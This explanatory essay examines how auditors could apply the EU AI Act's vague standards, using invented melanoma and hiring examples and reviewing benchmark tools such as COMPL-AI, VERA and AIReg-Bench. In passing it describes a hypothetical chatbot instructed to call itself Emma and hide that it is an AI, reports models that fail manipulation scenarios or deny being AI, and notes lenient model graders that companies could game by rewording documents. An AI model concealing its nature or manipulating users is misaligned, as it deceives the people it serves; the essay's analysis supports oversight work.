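Article 15 of the Act mentions backup systems as one way to make a system robust, but prescribes no test (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk). *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) breaks the Act's duties into checks that an examiner could carry out. Its checks for robustness include stress tests under extreme loads, deliberately injected faults and simulated attacks.

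These are sensible tests, but the checks cover only whether somebody has run them and don't specify what result is good enough. One tester might send the ranking program 10,000 applications in an hour, while another scrambles the dates on a few CVs. The program could pass the first test and fail the second. For accuracy, the list has a check on calibration, meaning whether a program that is 80% sure is right about 80% of the time. The examiner has to decide whether confidence and performance are "appropriately aligned", a phrase that repeats the Act's difficult word. Still, engineers could probably agree on a common set of faults and loads, so the missing method is one of the easier gaps to fill.

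Scope is harder to audit because the provider is the first to decide whether its system is high-risk. Recruitment is one of the purposes that normally make a system high-risk, but a system can be exempt from the duties if it poses no "significant risk of harm". Suppose a program copies job titles and dates from CVs into a table. The provider might call this clerical work. But if the program tends to leave out jobs from CVs with an unusual layout, and recruiters read only the table, some applicants could miss out on interviews.

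Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 amending law, a provider that classifies its own program as harmless must still document its reasons before release, and the authorities may ask to see them. But such a provider has little incentive to hire an auditor.

Legislators have already revised the definition of a "safety component", which affects the AI Act's scope. The recitals to the Omnibus say the original definition did not give providers "the necessary clarity". The new definition depends on whether the provider intends the AI to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. This is easier to audit because an auditor can read the stated purpose, but the audit then relies on the provider's own description.

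An auditor cannot settle a choice between values by gathering more evidence. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021), an analysis of the Commission's first draft of the Act, points out that common definitions of fairness are mutually exclusive. In the earlier example of 200 applicants, equal chances for qualified men and women led to unequal overall recommendation rates. If the program instead recommends 25 qualified people of each sex, the overall rates are equal, but a qualified woman then has a 63% chance of a recommendation (25 of 40) and a qualified man only 42% (25 of 60). An auditor can calculate all of these percentages and still not know which ones the Act requires to be equal.

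Mökander and colleagues also noticed that the 2021 draft did not assign some decisions to anyone. It required providers to keep a system's logs for an "appropriate" period, without stating whether the provider, a notified body or an authority would decide the length. The final Act added a minimum of six months. An auditor can therefore normally fail a provider that deletes its logs after five months, but may still not know whether seven months is long enough.

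Article 9 sets no fixed minimum for risk reduction. In the European Commission's consolidated text, the provider must reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". This wording does not specify who makes that judgment. In practice, the provider judges first, and an authority or court may overrule it years later.

### Two melanoma programs

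An invented example shows how two careful auditors can reach opposite verdicts under Article 15. Two providers test their melanoma programs on the same 10,000 people, 500 of whom have melanoma, a far higher proportion than in reality. The last column shows a useless program that labels everyone healthy.

| | Model A | Model B | Flags nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 300 | 450 | 0 |
| Melanomas missed | 200 | 50 | 500 |
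| False alarms | 100 | 600 | 0 |
| Healthy people correctly cleared | 9,400 | 8,900 | 9,500 |
| **Accuracy** (correct results out of 10,000) | 97.0% | 93.5% | 95.0% |
| **Share of melanomas found** | 60% | 90% | 0% |

An auditor who requires 95% accuracy passes Model A and fails Model B. An auditor who requires a program to find at least 80% of melanomas does the reverse. Both have calculated correctly, and both can cite the Act's phrase "appropriate level of accuracy". The first auditor would also have to pass the program that flags nobody.

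*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) describes a similar problem with a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare that a program that never detected it could score about as well in the general population. The paper identifies four choices behind any claim that a system is accurate enough: which metric to use, how to balance several metrics, how to measure them and where to set the threshold. Each choice is partly technical and partly a judgement about which harms matter, and each can change the verdict on Models A and B.

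#### Choosing a metric

Plain accuracy gives a missed melanoma the same weight as a false alarm. If a missed melanoma is *w* times as bad, the total harm is 200*w* + 100 for Model A and 50*w* + 600 for Model B. These are equal when *w* is 500 ÷ 150, or about 3.3, so Model B is better if a missed melanoma is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Most patients would probably put the figure much higher.

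Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss such weights, but warn that measuring a patient's death and a clinic's efficiency on the same scale is ethically controversial.

The auditor who required 95% accuracy may also have misread Article 15. The Commission's request for standards explains that "accuracy" in the Act means a system's ability to do the task it was designed for, not the statistic of the same name. The request does not specify which statistic the auditor should use instead.

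#### Balancing several metrics

Precision, the share of a model's alarms that are correct, is 75% for Model A (300 of 400) and 43% for Model B (450 of 1,050). A provider can combine precision and the share of melanomas found into a single number, the F-score. Model A scores higher on the usual version, which weights the two equally (0.67 to 0.58), but Model B scores higher on a common variant that puts more weight on finding melanomas (0.74 to 0.63).

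The combined score does not show which kind of error the provider chose to tolerate, so Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues favour reporting the metrics separately. But the auditor then needs a threshold for each metric.

#### Measuring the result

Now suppose the provider tests both programs on a dataset in which half the people have melanoma. Each program recognises both sick and healthy people as well as before, but Model A's accuracy drops to 79.5% and Model B's to 91.8%. Both now fail the 95% requirement, and Model B is more accurate than Model A. An accuracy criterion therefore needs to state what kind of population the test data should represent.

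An average can also hide poor performance in one group. Suppose 40 of the 500 people with melanoma have dark skin, and Model B finds the disease in only 24 of them. It still finds 90% of cases overall, but only 60% in this group. Because the group is small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 75%, but even the top of that range is below the 80% requirement. The Act requires the provider to document accuracy for specific groups, so the auditor should be able to see the problem, but the Act does not state whether every group must reach the same threshold.

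#### Setting the threshold

An obvious benchmark is the doctor the program would replace. Suppose dermatologists find 425 of the 500 melanomas and raise 300 false alarms. Model B finds more melanomas than they do but raises twice as many false alarms. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether a system should have to beat humans on one metric or on all of them, and whether it should be compared with the average doctor or the best.

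The same program could also be accurate enough for one clinic but not for another, depending on how it is used. One suggestion is that a program replacing a dermatologist's yearly check-ups of high-risk patients should do better than the dermatologist, whereas a lower standard may be enough for one that only supplements visits to a family doctor.

### The dispute over deliberate vagueness

Mökander and colleagues wanted the Commission to translate the draft Act's vague concepts into criteria that an auditor could verify, because "audits presuppose a benchmark against which to audit". They supported the draft overall and thought companies should be free to strike their own ethical balance within the law. But they objected that without more guidance, neither a provider nor an auditor could show that the balance was lawful.

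Defenders of the wording reply that EU product law deliberately leaves technical detail to standards so that the law still applies as technology changes. If the Commission had put an accuracy figure in its 2021 proposal, it might well have been out of date before the high-risk duties began to apply. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, who criticize how little guidance exists, agree that uniform thresholds "cannot work" across the many uses of AI that the Act covers.

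This is a good argument against putting numbers in Article 15. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that, under the Commission's own guide to EU product rules, a law should also be worded precisely enough for authorities to assess compliance even when no standard exists. The accuracy requirement seems to fail this test, which its defenders would apply to any other product law. A toy inspector without the standard cylinder could still see that a marble is a choking hazard, but an inspector without an AI standard cannot tell whether 88% is "appropriate" for a ranking program.

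EU legislators nevertheless used similar wording again in 2026. The Act's newest ban, which has applied since 2 December, covers AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. It includes some systems never intended for this purpose, if their providers lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The recitals to the Digital Omnibus on AI list possible safeguards such as filters and training a model to refuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. If a filter stops 98 of 100 attempts, an auditor still has to decide whether two failures are too many.

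#### Can standards bodies fill the gap?

The defence also assumes that standards will supply what the law omits. Critics including Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt doubt that standards bodies have the standing to settle questions of value. Citing a 2024 article by these three, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues write that European standardisation typically avoids hard normative questions. They expect the accuracy standard to describe how to choose and document metrics, but to leave the difficult choices to providers and eventually to the authorities.

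In the melanoma example, a committee of engineers could work out that the choice between the models depends on whether a missed melanoma is 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Patients, doctors and health insurers have as good a claim as the engineers to decide whether it is. Few of these people sit on the committee, and voters cannot remove its members.

Standards do contain value choices, and the objection goes too far if it denies this. Whoever set the size of the toy cylinder decided how much risk to accept, since a larger cylinder would keep more small parts away from children but also more toys off the shelves. That choice caused little controversy because nearly everyone wants to prevent choking, and the same cylinder protects all children. By contrast, the choice of a fairness measure for hiring determines which applicants gain at the expense of others. Standards bodies can probably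 settle test methods for AI, and perhaps thresholds where people broadly agree about the harm, but they are poorly suited to choosing between definitions of fairness.

### Auditing without waiting for standards

*AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, an article in Compact, a journal published by the accounting firm KPMG, argues that auditors can start now even though the standards are unclear. It says they can assess the main risks, pick criteria that suit the system and apply techniques they already know from IT audits. KPMG sells audits, so it stands to gain if companies commission them before the standards are ready. The argument could still be right, and readers can check it against the fictional case in the article.

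The article proposes auditing SmartLoan-App, an AI system that decides who gets a loan, for fairness, reliability and security. To test reliability, the auditor resubmits applications that the system has already processed and checks that the scores and decisions are the same. An unchanged system fails if it approves an application one day and rejects the same application the next. This test needs no European standard, but a system that makes the same bad decision every time would pass it.

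To assess fairness, the auditor compares approval rates between groups such as men and women. If the system approves 60% of men and 52% of women, the auditor can report a difference of eight percentage points but cannot determine whether the system passes, because the article sets no limit.

Compact says that criteria are "not fixed or universal" and that auditors should use professional judgement. It recognises that this could make audits inconsistent, and recommends adopting known frameworks, such as ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's, and disclosing how the auditor chose and applied the criteria. But an auditor could not determine from ISO/IEC 42001 whether eight points is too many. The article also acknowledges that the standard alone cannot provide the assurance the AI Act requires.

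Compact also calls for criteria that reflect the "expectations and preferences of the stakeholders". The stakeholders include the client paying for the audit and the rejected applicant, but the applicant is unlikely to be present when the auditor picks a limit.

Before the standards arrive, a risk-based audit can therefore still reveal unstable results, missing records and large differences between groups, many of which companies could fix immediately. But auditors cannot honestly conclude that SmartLoan-App meets a requirement whose threshold nobody has set. Such an audit may satisfy a client that wants to find faults, but it should not lead to a certificate of compliance.

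### When the wording is too precise

Exact wording can also produce bad audits. New York City's hiring law, for example, uses a formula that gives a perfect score to some biased tools. The EU nearly made a different mistake in its 2021 draft of the AI Act, which required datasets to be "free of errors" and complete. That criterion is clear, but almost every large dataset would fail it because of a few mistyped dates or wrong labels. Mökander and colleagues warned that when a requirement is too strict, companies stop treating it as a real target and compliance becomes box-ticking.

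The draft AI Act required datasets to be free of errors, a criterion that nearly every provider would have failed. The final Act requires this only as far as possible, which makes the criterion hard to fail. A provider whose dataset has 5% wrong labels can now argue that it did its best, and to judge that claim, an auditor would need to know what better data would have cost.

Numerical thresholds have similar problems. If Article 15 required 95% accuracy, Model B would be illegal but the program that flags nobody would be lawful. If it instead required programs to find 80% of melanomas, a provider could comply by flagging all 10,000 people, which would cause 9,500 false alarms. Adding a limit of 500 false alarms would prevent this, but it would also rule out Model B, even if doctors would accept its 600 false alarms in exchange for finding 450 melanomas.

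Thresholds may still be a good idea. But a workable threshold needs at least two metrics, a description of the test population and a specific use, and somebody has to revise it when circumstances change. All of that is hard to fit into an article of a law.

### Four remedies

The remedies differ mainly in who makes the missing choice. The table applies each to Model A, which finds 60% of melanomas.

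| Remedy | Who chooses | What an auditor could conclude about Model A | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds by sector, such as "finds at least 80% of melanomas" | A regulator or standards committee | It fails | The threshold may suit only one use and can go out of date |
| Mandatory justification | The provider | It fails if it contradicts the provider's own reasons | The provider can pick convenient reasons |
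| Guidance from a regulator | The Commission or a national authority | It probably passes or probably fails, depending on the guidance | A court may disagree |
| A "not determinable" result | Nobody yet | No verdict, but the report publishes the 60% | Auditors may overuse it |

#### Thresholds by sector

Thresholds work best where people agree on the harm and can check whether the system's answer was right. They suit melanoma detection because a laboratory can confirm each diagnosis. In hiring, nobody finds out how well the rejected applicants would have done the job, so it is hard to set a good threshold. If the threshold measured agreement with past recruiters, a program could pass by copying their prejudices.

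Even within medicine, a program that replaces a specialist needs a higher threshold than one that assists a family doctor. In the recitals to the Digital Omnibus, the legislators ask the Commission to request standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and an older product law, such as the one on medical devices. Those standards would be a natural place for thresholds, but they are supposed to build on the general AI standards, most of which are unfinished.

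#### Mandatory justification

Annex IV of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, already requires the technical documentation to describe "the appropriateness of the performance metrics" for the system. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues would like providers to also document the value judgements behind their metrics and how they built those judgements into the system.

A competent writer could justify either model. Model A's provider would cite the harm of needless biopsies and patient anxiety, and Model B's would cite deaths from undetected cancer. An auditor who confirmed that both providers had given reasons would learn almost nothing.

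A justification is much easier to audit if the provider has to quantify the trade-off before testing. Suppose Model A's provider declares that one missed melanoma is as bad as ten false alarms. Model A's errors are then as bad as 2,100 false alarms (200 × 10 + 100), and Model B's are as bad as 1,100 (50 × 10 + 600). Model A does worse by its own provider's standard, and an auditor can point this out without taking a view on the value of a life. Article 9 already requires "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so a duty to state the trade-off in advance would be a modest addition.

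The provider could still declare a convenient ratio. If it claimed that a missed melanoma is only twice as bad as a false alarm, Model A would win with the lower score, 500 against 700. That claim would be embarrassing to defend in public, which is a good reason to publish the ratio. At present, the provider does not have to publish its technical documentation.

#### Guidance from regulators

Guidance can include examples, and a regulator can revise it without a new law. On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which give practical examples of which systems are high-risk. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), an article by a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has also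 issued its *Technical documentation guideline*, which explains what providers should put in their files.

The European Commission states in its draft guidelines on scope that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. It also plans guidelines on the high-risk requirements, which would be much more useful to an auditor who wants to know what "appropriate" accuracy means.

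Guidance on "acceptable" risk could borrow from older safety law. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting the phrase using proportionality and the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that principle, a company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

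Suppose Model A's provider could adjust its program to perform like Model B, and each extra false alarm led to a €200 examination. The adjustment would lead to 500 more examinations, costing €100,000, and would find 150 more melanomas, at about €670 each. Few people would call that cost grossly disproportionate, so Model A's remaining risk would not be acceptable.

The calculation lets an auditor support a judgement with an argument instead of just an adjective, but it may not match the Act. Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks as far as is "technically feasible", and that clause does not mention cost. If a court took those words literally, even an expensive improvement could be compulsory.

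#### Reporting "not determinable"

An auditor may have every record it needs and still be unable to reach a verdict because nobody has set the threshold. Accountants can decline to give an opinion when evidence is missing, but here the criterion is missing, and an audit report should make that difference clear. An auditor could mark each requirement as met, not met or not determinable. For Model A, the report might state that the provider declared its accuracy correctly, that the program finds 60% of melanomas, and that no official source establishes whether 60% is appropriate.

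This is more honest than a pass based on a threshold the auditor made up. It also keeps the useful part of the audit, since a hospital that reads "60%" can decide for itself whether that figure is acceptable.

Auditors might overuse "not determinable" to avoid failing a client. The rules should therefore forbid it when every reasonable reading of the law leads to the same verdict. No plausible meaning of "appropriate" covers the program that flags nobody, so an auditor should fail it without waiting for a standard. When auditors do use "not determinable", they should have to name the missing decision, such as the lowest acceptable share of melanomas found, and identify who could make it.

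Auditors could use this result in voluntary audits straight away, since no law prescribes the outcomes of those audits. If many auditors then reported that they could not reach a verdict because of the same few words, the Commission would know which guidance to write first.

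## Scoring AI models against the Act with benchmark tests

Several groups of researchers have tried to fill the gaps in the AI Act with benchmark tests. A benchmark test is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as 500 exam questions that a computer marks right or wrong. The researchers derive technical requirements from the Act, attach tests to them and report the scores. If this worked, auditors could use scores to apply vague terms in the Act such as "appropriate".

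COMPL-AI was the first framework for scoring large language models against the Act with benchmark tests. ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI launched it on 16 October 2024, according to INSAIT (2024). The Decoder's *Researchers unveil first framework to assess AI models against EU regulations* quotes a Commission spokesperson who welcomed it as "a first step".

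*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) derives 18 technical requirements from the Act and links 12 of them to public benchmark tests. The paper states that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software and that its results have no legal force.

### From Article 15 to a score

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be robust, and Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them against attacks. Guldimann and colleagues turn these duties into a technical requirement called "robustness and predictability", which they measure with five tests. The table shows the results for two models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and the much smaller Mistral-7B.

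| What the model has to do | How the test scores it | GPT-4 Turbo | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 500 general-knowledge questions after changes such as typos or extra spaces | Accuracy with the changes divided by accuracy without them, up to 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Read a yes-or-no question and its answer, then answer an altered question whose answer is the opposite | Share correct | 0.87 | 0.28 |
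| Judge the sentiment of a film review after a small edit has reversed it | Share correct | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| Forecast a figure that cannot fall, such as the pole vault world record, for five dates | How well the forecasts rise with the dates, from 0 to 1 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Describe a topic, then rewrite each sentence from its key facts | Whether the two versions contradict each other, as judged by ChatGPT | 0.87 | 0.70 |
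| **Average** | | **0.90** | **0.53** |

The 0.90 is a simple average, although the five scales mean different things. In the first test, a model that answers 40% of questions correctly with or without typos gets a perfect score, because only the loss of accuracy counts. In the second, a coin toss would score about 0.5. Mistral-7B's 0.28 suggests that it often repeated the answer it had just seen.

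### The first results and the leaderboard

Guldimann and colleagues tested 12 models. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest overall score, 0.81, and Llama 2-7B the lowest, 0.67. Small models tended to be less robust. Every model did well at avoiding toxic content (0.96 to 0.99) and much worse on fairness (0.37 to 0.63).

All the models got the same score on two requirements. They scored 0 for marking their output as AI-generated, because none came with a watermark that the researchers could check, and 1 for protecting personal data, because the test could not detect any memorised data.

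The researchers concluded that no model they examined fully complied with the Act, mainly because developers disclosed too little about how they had trained their models. An auditor could identify this missing documentation without running any benchmarks.

The current version of COMPL-AI has at least 23 benchmarks and runs on Inspect, an open-source framework for evaluating models. Its latest results are on a public leaderboard on Hugging Face. A higher score there than in 2024 would not by itself show that models have become more compliant, because the tests change. The log of the original leaderboard, LatticeFlow's *compl-ai-board* (2024), lists new benchmarks on 2 December 2024, less than seven weeks after the launch.

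### A wider list of checks

In December 2025, Buscemi and colleagues published a mapping of the Act's duties for high-risk systems that goes well beyond benchmarks. It sorts the duties into 11 requirements, splits these into 48 parts and attaches 66 verification activities. Each activity is either a control, such as confirming that an operator can take over from the system, or a test, such as checking a dataset for under-represented groups.

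Only 13 of the 66 activities are tests. The other 53 cover matters such as who is responsible for each task, whether the company tracks versions of its datasets and whether users can contest a decision. An auditor cannot settle any of these by sending questions to a language model. The proportion depends on how finely the researchers divided the duties, but it suggests that even a perfect set of benchmarks would cover only a small part of an audit.

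Buscemi and colleagues illustrated the mapping with one product, a program for detecting cyberattacks on vehicles' internal networks that the truck maker Scania is testing. Some entries describe completed work, such as tests under heavy simulated traffic, while others are instructions, such as to ensure that the program has a fallback mode. The example shows that the categories fit a real product, but the researchers did not test whether a second assessor would reach the same findings or whether the checks catch real faults.

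### VERA and the reading of scores

In *VERA*, Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026) treat measuring a model and interpreting the result as separate problems. Most of them work at the French bank BNP Paribas, where engineers run the tests but managers approve the models. In one review, someone asked why a model had scored 0.50 for disclosing that it was an AI. To answer, staff had to search a 209-line log for ten responses.

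VERA is a dashboard built on COMPL-AI's requirements. A reviewer can click on a score to see the tests behind it and an example of the model's answers. VERA also measures the energy each test run uses. Where no test exists, people fill in a form or review the matter themselves, and the dashboard labels the result to distinguish it from a measurement.

The researchers evaluated VERA in two ways. First, they ran four models through five of the requirements. The dashboard combines four of these into a "Trust Factor" out of 100, shown here for two of the models:

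| | Weight | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to cyberattacks | 35% | 0.375 | 0.500 |
| Avoiding toxic content | 25% | 0.750 | 0.596 |
| Privacy | 20% | 0.728 | 0.728 |
| Robustness | 20% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| **Trust Factor** | | **66.4** | **67.0** |

All four models had the same privacy score because the test scanned 230 synthetic bank documents instead of the models. They also had the same robustness score because VERA used a simple substitute for the proper test, which could not run on the bank's setup. These two scores add about 35 points to every model's total, or more than half of Llama's 66.4. The paper discloses this, and the dashboard marks the substitute test, but someone who looked only at the total would not know.

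Second, ten people answered six questions about a set of results using the raw files, and then six similar questions using the VERA dashboard. They got 27 of 60 right with the files and 42 of 60 with the dashboard, a statistically significant difference. The typical time per question fell from 56 to 30 seconds, but with so few people that difference could be due to chance.

All ten participants used the raw files before the dashboard, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Nine were AI researchers, not the compliance staff the bank built the tool for. Participants did worse with the dashboard on one type of question, counting the tests that had been run. Seven could do this from the raw files, but only three could from the dashboard, which groups tests by requirement. An auditor needs that count to know how much evidence supports a score. The study also tested only whether people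 could find facts, not whether they made better decisions about which models to approve.

### From a score to a claim of compliance

Suppose a company builds a customer-service chatbot on GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 0.97 in COMPL-AI for disclosing that it is an AI. The company concludes from this score that its chatbot meets the Act's disclosure duty. That conclusion depends on several steps, any of which can fail.

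#### The reading of the law

The disclosure requirement has a clear basis in Article 50, which requires providers to design AI systems so that people know they are interacting with one. Some of COMPL-AI's other requirements have a weaker basis. For example, it derives "corrigibility", roughly how easily people can correct a system, from Article 7. That article covers adding new uses to the high-risk list, and how easily people can reverse an outcome is one factor in that decision, but it does not require providers to make their models corrigible.

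The requirement on toxic content relies mostly on the Act's recitals, which help interpret the law but do not create duties by themselves. A lawyer could reasonably reject either reading, in which case a score for the requirement would not be evidence of compliance.

#### The fit between test and requirement

COMPL-AI tests disclosure with 74 yes-or-no questions, some of them deliberately misleading, and counts how often the model denies being human. Article 50, however, requires that people be informed that they are dealing with an AI. A customer who never asks might not learn this from a chatbot with a perfect score. A chat window clearly labelled "AI assistant" might inform everyone, even if the model gets some of the questions wrong.

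In other cases the test measures something only loosely related to the requirement. For "interpretability", COMPL-AI checks whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. This is useful to know, but it does not help a recruiter understand why a program rejected an applicant.

The privacy test gives the model people's names and checks whether it completes their email addresses. Without access to the models' training data, the researchers had to guess which names to try, and they describe the test as largely ineffective. The perfect scores are therefore very weak evidence that the models protect personal data.

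#### The model and the finished product

COMPL-AI tests a model in isolation, but customers use a product that also includes instructions, filters and a screen design. If the company instructed its chatbot to call itself Emma and avoid mentioning AI, the score of 0.97 would no longer apply. A filter could also make the chatbot more honest than the model. Similarly, questions about film reviews and pole vaulting don't show whether a ranking program built on the same model can handle an unusual CV.

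LARA, a newer testing platform from the non-profit Aithos, comes closer to real use. *All 12 leading AI models fail EU law checks, study says* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that LARA puts models in ten scenarios drawn from the AI Act and the GDPR, including unlawful manipulation and psychological profiling. According to Aithos, all 12 models failed core checks, and some broke the law in up to 93% of the scenarios tested.

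These results are worrying, but the Act places its duties on the companies that provide and use AI systems, not on the models. A failed scenario shows what a product built on the model might do if the company takes no precautions, so an auditor would still have to test the product.

#### The missing pass mark

A score of 0.97 on 74 questions means the model gave about two wrong answers. Like Article 15, Article 50 sets no numerical threshold. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot draw firm conclusions about compliance from their scores until official standards exist.

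Dashboard designers choose the limits that determine how results are coloured. VERA shows a total in green if it is at least 70 points, and all four models scored below that. If the bank had set the limit at 65, three would have been green. Quériaux and colleagues acknowledge that the limits are policy choices and do not come from the Act.

#### The average

In COMPL-AI's overall score, strong results on some requirements can make up for failure on another. Mistral-7B and Yi-34B both scored 0.68 overall in 2024, but Mistral-7B denied being human in 99% of the disclosure questions and Yi-34B in only 36%. A company choosing a model for its chatbot would need to know about this difference, which the overall score does not show.

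The same happens within a single requirement. Mistral-7B scored 1.00 on one fairness test, which checks whether a person's sex affects the model's judgement of their income, and 0.02 on the other, which compares the recommendations it gives to people from different groups. The average, 0.51, is far from both scores.

Missing tests also distort averages. GPT-4 Turbo's average robustness score is 0.90 and Claude 3 Opus's is 0.81, but Claude's average covers only two of the five tests because the researchers could not run the others. On those two tests alone, GPT-4 Turbo leads by 0.01.

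The method of averaging can also change how models rank. Llama 2-13B came out slightly ahead of Yi-34B when the researchers averaged scores by technical requirement, but behind it when they first grouped the requirements under the Act's ethical principles.

### Do human assessors agree?

Benchmarks might still be preferable if human assessors were no more consistent. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) tested human consistency in *AIReg-Bench* by giving legal experts the same documents to judge against the AI Act. Providers rarely publish their technical documentation, so the researchers had a language model write 120 excerpts about fictional high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring. They steered the model towards describing violations of the Act in about two-thirds of the excerpts. Each excerpt dealt with one of five articles, on risk management, data, logging, human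 oversight, or accuracy and robustness.

Six lawyers, law graduates and law students took part. Three of them read each excerpt and rated the probability that the system complied, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Researchers commonly want at least 0.8 before they rely on such ratings, and Marino and colleagues consider 0.651 too low for strong conclusions.

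The experts' largest disagreement was over the risk management of a credit-scoring system, which they rated 1, 5 and 5. If they had been auditors, one would probably have failed the system and two would have passed it on the same evidence. On average, they disagreed most about Article 10, on data, and Article 15, on accuracy and robustness.

Much of the disagreement came from two assessors. One tended to score about 0.9 points too low and the other about 0.6 points too high. Without them, alpha rises to about 0.79, so shared training might help a good deal. Until assessors have that training, a company free to choose between these two could raise its score by about one and a half points on a five-point scale without changing its product.

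The figure may not apply to real audits. The experts saw short excerpts and, unlike an auditor, could not question the company. They might have agreed more if they had seen more evidence. But real documentation is longer, and its faults may be harder to spot than planted breaches. Few participants were likely to have much experience with the Act, which no court had interpreted. The study also cannot separate disagreement about the law from disagreement about the facts.

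Marino and colleagues then gave the same task to ten language models and compared each model's ratings with the experts' median. They used a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large differences more than small ones, where 1 again means perfect agreement. The models scored between 0.624 and 0.863. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best and was within one point of the median on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts.

Kappa and alpha are different measures, and taking the median removes much of the experts' disagreement, so these scores don't show that Gemini judges compliance better than the experts do. For the credit-scoring system rated 1, 5 and 5, the median is 5, so a model that answered 5 would count as agreeing perfectly. Agreement with the median also doesn't prove that an answer is legally correct.

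Some models were also lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini rated compliance higher than the median for 54% of the excerpts and lower for only 2%. Newer models may do better, but a company that used a lenient model to check its own documents would get false reassurance, and it could keep rewording the documents until the rating improved.

### Sensible uses of the scores

Benchmarks are most useful for comparing two versions of the same model under the same conditions. INSAIT used COMPL-AI to compare models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with the Llama and Qwen models they were based on, and found that DeepSeek's versions were better at limiting toxic content. A company can run the same comparison after every update and notice a drop in a score, for example from 0.95 to 0.70, even if the law sets no threshold for it.

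A bad score on a single test can also be more informative than a good one, especially once developers can train their models on the published questions. If a model says it is human in response to most of the disclosure questions, as Yi-34B did, the company knows that it must fix the problem in the finished product or choose another model.

An auditor could use a benchmark to test whether a system meets an existing criterion, for example that a released chatbot never claims to be human when a customer sincerely asks. The auditor would put 200 unpublished questions to the chatbot itself and report every failure, without averaging the result with its scores for general knowledge or toxicity.

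COMPL-AI's gaps are also useful. Guldimann and colleagues found no adequate way to measure how well a language model's answers can be explained, and no clear technical definition of corrigibility, so they scored neither. An auditor who has to assess explainability under the Act can cite this to justify not reporting a score, and the committees writing the standards can see which test methods are missing.

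## Assessing frontier models against rules their developers wrote

Benchmark scores have no official pass mark, and the EU largely lets developers of the most capable general-purpose models set their own.

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, those capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the postponement of the high-risk duties does not affect them.

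The voluntary Code of Practice fills in some of the detail. A provider that signs it must write and follow a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the provider will assess risks, which risks it will accept and what it will do about the others.

Some developers had such documents before the Code existed. OpenAI evaluates its models under its Preparedness Framework, and outside teams test particular capabilities with their own methods.

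### Keeping a promise and promising enough

Suppose a developer's framework requires the company to ask each new model 200 questions about growing dangerous viruses before release, and to delay the release if the model answers more than 40% correctly. The latest model answers 72 correctly, or 36%, and the company releases it.

An assessor can read the logs, repeat the test and confirm that the company ran it before the release, which establishes that the company did what it said it would do. But the assessor cannot tell from the framework whether 40% is a safe limit. With a limit of 30%, the company would have had to hold back the same model. The company could also raise the limit to 50% before its next release, and an assessor applying the new limit would pass that model too.

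The check is still useful. A developer that publishes its limit before testing cannot quietly choose one afterwards to suit the result, and outsiders can see the 40% limit and criticise it. But a pass shows only that the company met its own goals, as with Google's privacy assessments for the US Federal Trade Commission.

### From Commitment 8 to a checkable condition

The Code also contains requirements that the companies did not write. Commitment 8 deals with who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study from 28 October, interprets its three measures. Measure 8.1 requires the provider to allocate four responsibilities:

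- **Risk oversight:** supervising how the company manages risk
- **Risk ownership:** managing the risks themselves
- **Risk support and monitoring:** helping the people who manage the risks, and watching how they do it
- **Risk assurance:** checking whether the whole arrangement works

The provider must describe the allocation in its framework. The study concentrates on Measure 8.1 because that measure needs the most clarification, and includes a detailed checklist for it. The table uses an invented criterion to show how an auditor could derive a test for risk assurance from the Code.

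| Step | Risk assurance |
|---|---|
| Requirement in the Code | The provider allocates responsibility for risk assurance and describes this in its framework |
| Criterion | "The framework in force on the audit date names the team responsible for risk assurance and lists its tasks" |
| Test procedure | Read the framework, then ask the team for its work from the past year |

The criterion is reliable because two auditors with the same framework should reach the same answer, but it is far from complete. A company could meet it by naming one engineer who does the job part-time, or by naming the head of the team that trains the models, who would then be checking her own work.

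An auditor could also require that nobody on the team develops or sells models, and that the team has sent the board a written report within the past 12 months. Both conditions are easy to check, but adding them involves interpreting the Code, and a company may object that they go too far.

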